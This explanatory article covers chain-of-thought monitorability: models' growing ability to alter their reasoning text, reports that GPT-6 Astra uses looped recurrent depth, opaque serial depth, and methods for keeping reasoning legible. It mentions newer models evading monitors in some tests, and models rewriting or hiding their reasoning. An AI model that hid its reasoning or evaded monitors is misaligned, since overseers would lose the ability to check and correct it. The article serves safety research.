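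Controllability has risen even more abruptly. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, on reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. High controllability is a different weakness from silent reasoning, because a model that can alter what it writes makes the text less reliable evidence even if nothing important is missing.

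Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent. The trends in both proxies are worrying, although they measure what a model can do rather than what it usually does. A model that can rewrite its reasoning when asked doesn't necessarily intend to deceive anyone.

### GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The report alarmed safety researchers. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on Astra's design, quotes one former OpenAI researcher who wrote that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

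Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra is looped, but he points out that Pachocki's statement about depth doesn't confirm it, because a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also match his statement.

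OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, confirmed that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table separates OpenAI's statements from what others have reported or argued.

| Question | OpenAI's position | Reports and outside views |
|---|---|---|
| Is Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol? | Yes | Critics agree |
| Does its text contain hidden messages? | No evidence of steganography | – |
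| Does it use recurrent depth? | Depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | The Information reported that it does |
| Did architecture cause the decline? | The downward trend has other causes | Understanding AI thinks looping seems to have contributed |
| Could monitorability fall further? | Not beyond a limit, which OpenAI has not defined | Critics expect more looping, at OpenAI or elsewhere |

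The cause of the decline is still unsettled. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to the model's greater intelligence rather than its architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability gains explain much of the decline, but suggests that another factor may be pretraining data containing many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

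Raschka notes that Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, and thinks monitorability fell mostly because the text is shorter and less informative. In this view, a capable model writes less because it has fewer mistakes to correct. That could explain some of the decline, but according to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so Astra's text seems to be less informative than Sol's even when it is equally long.

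OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes do improve silent reasoning, which complicates the company's position on architecture. This finding is compatible with what Pachocki wrote in September if better pretraining was already reducing monitorability and architecture reduced it further. To measure how much looping contributes, OpenAI would need to compare a looped model with one without loops, trained on the same data to the same accuracy.

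### Looping within a token

Looped models can still write out their reasoning, so Kahn is wrong to say in his article that looped models in general create no chain of thought and that their final answer is their only output in natural language.

Raschka compares looping with recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a hidden state from one word to the next. A looped transformer repeats its layers at a single position. After the loops end, the model picks a token, and only that token returns to the bottom layer. Latent thoughts work more like recurrent networks, because the whole vector passes to the next position.

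GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a result can pass through at most that many before the model has to turn it into a word.

| Design, with 12 layers | Layers in a row without a word |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 12 |
| Two loops | 24 |
| Six latent thoughts | 84 |
| Twenty latent thoughts | 252 |

With six latent thoughts, the model makes one pass at the marker that opens latent mode and one for each thought, so the chain's length is 7 × 12 = 84. Each additional thought adds 12. In a model with two loops, the chain never exceeds 24, however much the model writes, because each written word ends the chain.

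Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this idea into a measure that companies could publish. Opaque serial depth, a concept from Google DeepMind, is a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting any of it into words. Two loops add much less of this depth than latent thoughts do, but the difference disappears as loops are added. Huginn's 32 passes add up to 132 layers for each token, more than the six latent thoughts in the table provide.

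The limit also depends on how a looped model stores its earlier work. A transformer keeps a cache of attention data from previous tokens. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that Raschka describes, each loop has its own cache, so the second loop's results at one token don't enter the first loop at the next. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises the possibility that if the loops shared a cache, those results could enter the first loop, and a chain of unwritten reasoning might continue from token to token. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache, but the model performed worse.

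Some designs combine the two approaches. The full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, feeds back both the chosen token and the final hidden state that produced it. In a base model with about a billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. Raschka says nobody has shown that the shorter texts are less faithful.

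Many critics worry less about Astra than about what comes next, because if a little looping makes a model more efficient, companies have a reason to try more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, others might. Korbak and two other safety researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, later urged companies that rely on monitorability not to reduce it further. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

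### What long tasks still put into words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, but recommends investing in it. One reason to invest is that a transformer has a limited number of layers to compute with before each token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that the model therefore has to write down some of its reasoning on difficult tasks, using the text as working memory.

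Suppose a model can do at most 30 dependent steps between one written result and the next. It then has to write at least nine intermediate results to complete a calculation with 300 such steps. Someone who reads those results will know roughly where the calculation went, though not how the model got from one to the next. If the model's limit rises to 100 steps, it only has to write two. As models improve in this way, the text is still useful, but it shows less of the same calculation.

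Long chains of thought are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitorability improves as models reason at greater length, and that monitors that see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that newer models have become better at evading monitors in some tests. But Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI said in September that Astra could not yet hide its methods consistently on complicated problems.

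Developers can also get more of the reasoning into the text. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, but it uses more computing power. Developers can also ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning it writes in reply. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this improved monitoring. The model might make up the new reasoning afterwards, so that needs checking too.

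*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. However, the reward doesn't require the text to contain the steps that produced the output, because a text that gave the answer in its first line would also be informative about it.

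Changing a written result would help show whether the model uses it as working memory. In the 300-step calculation, a researcher could change the fourth written result and let the model continue. If the later results follow from the new number, the model was relying on the text, but if they follow from the old one, it had kept a copy in its hidden states.
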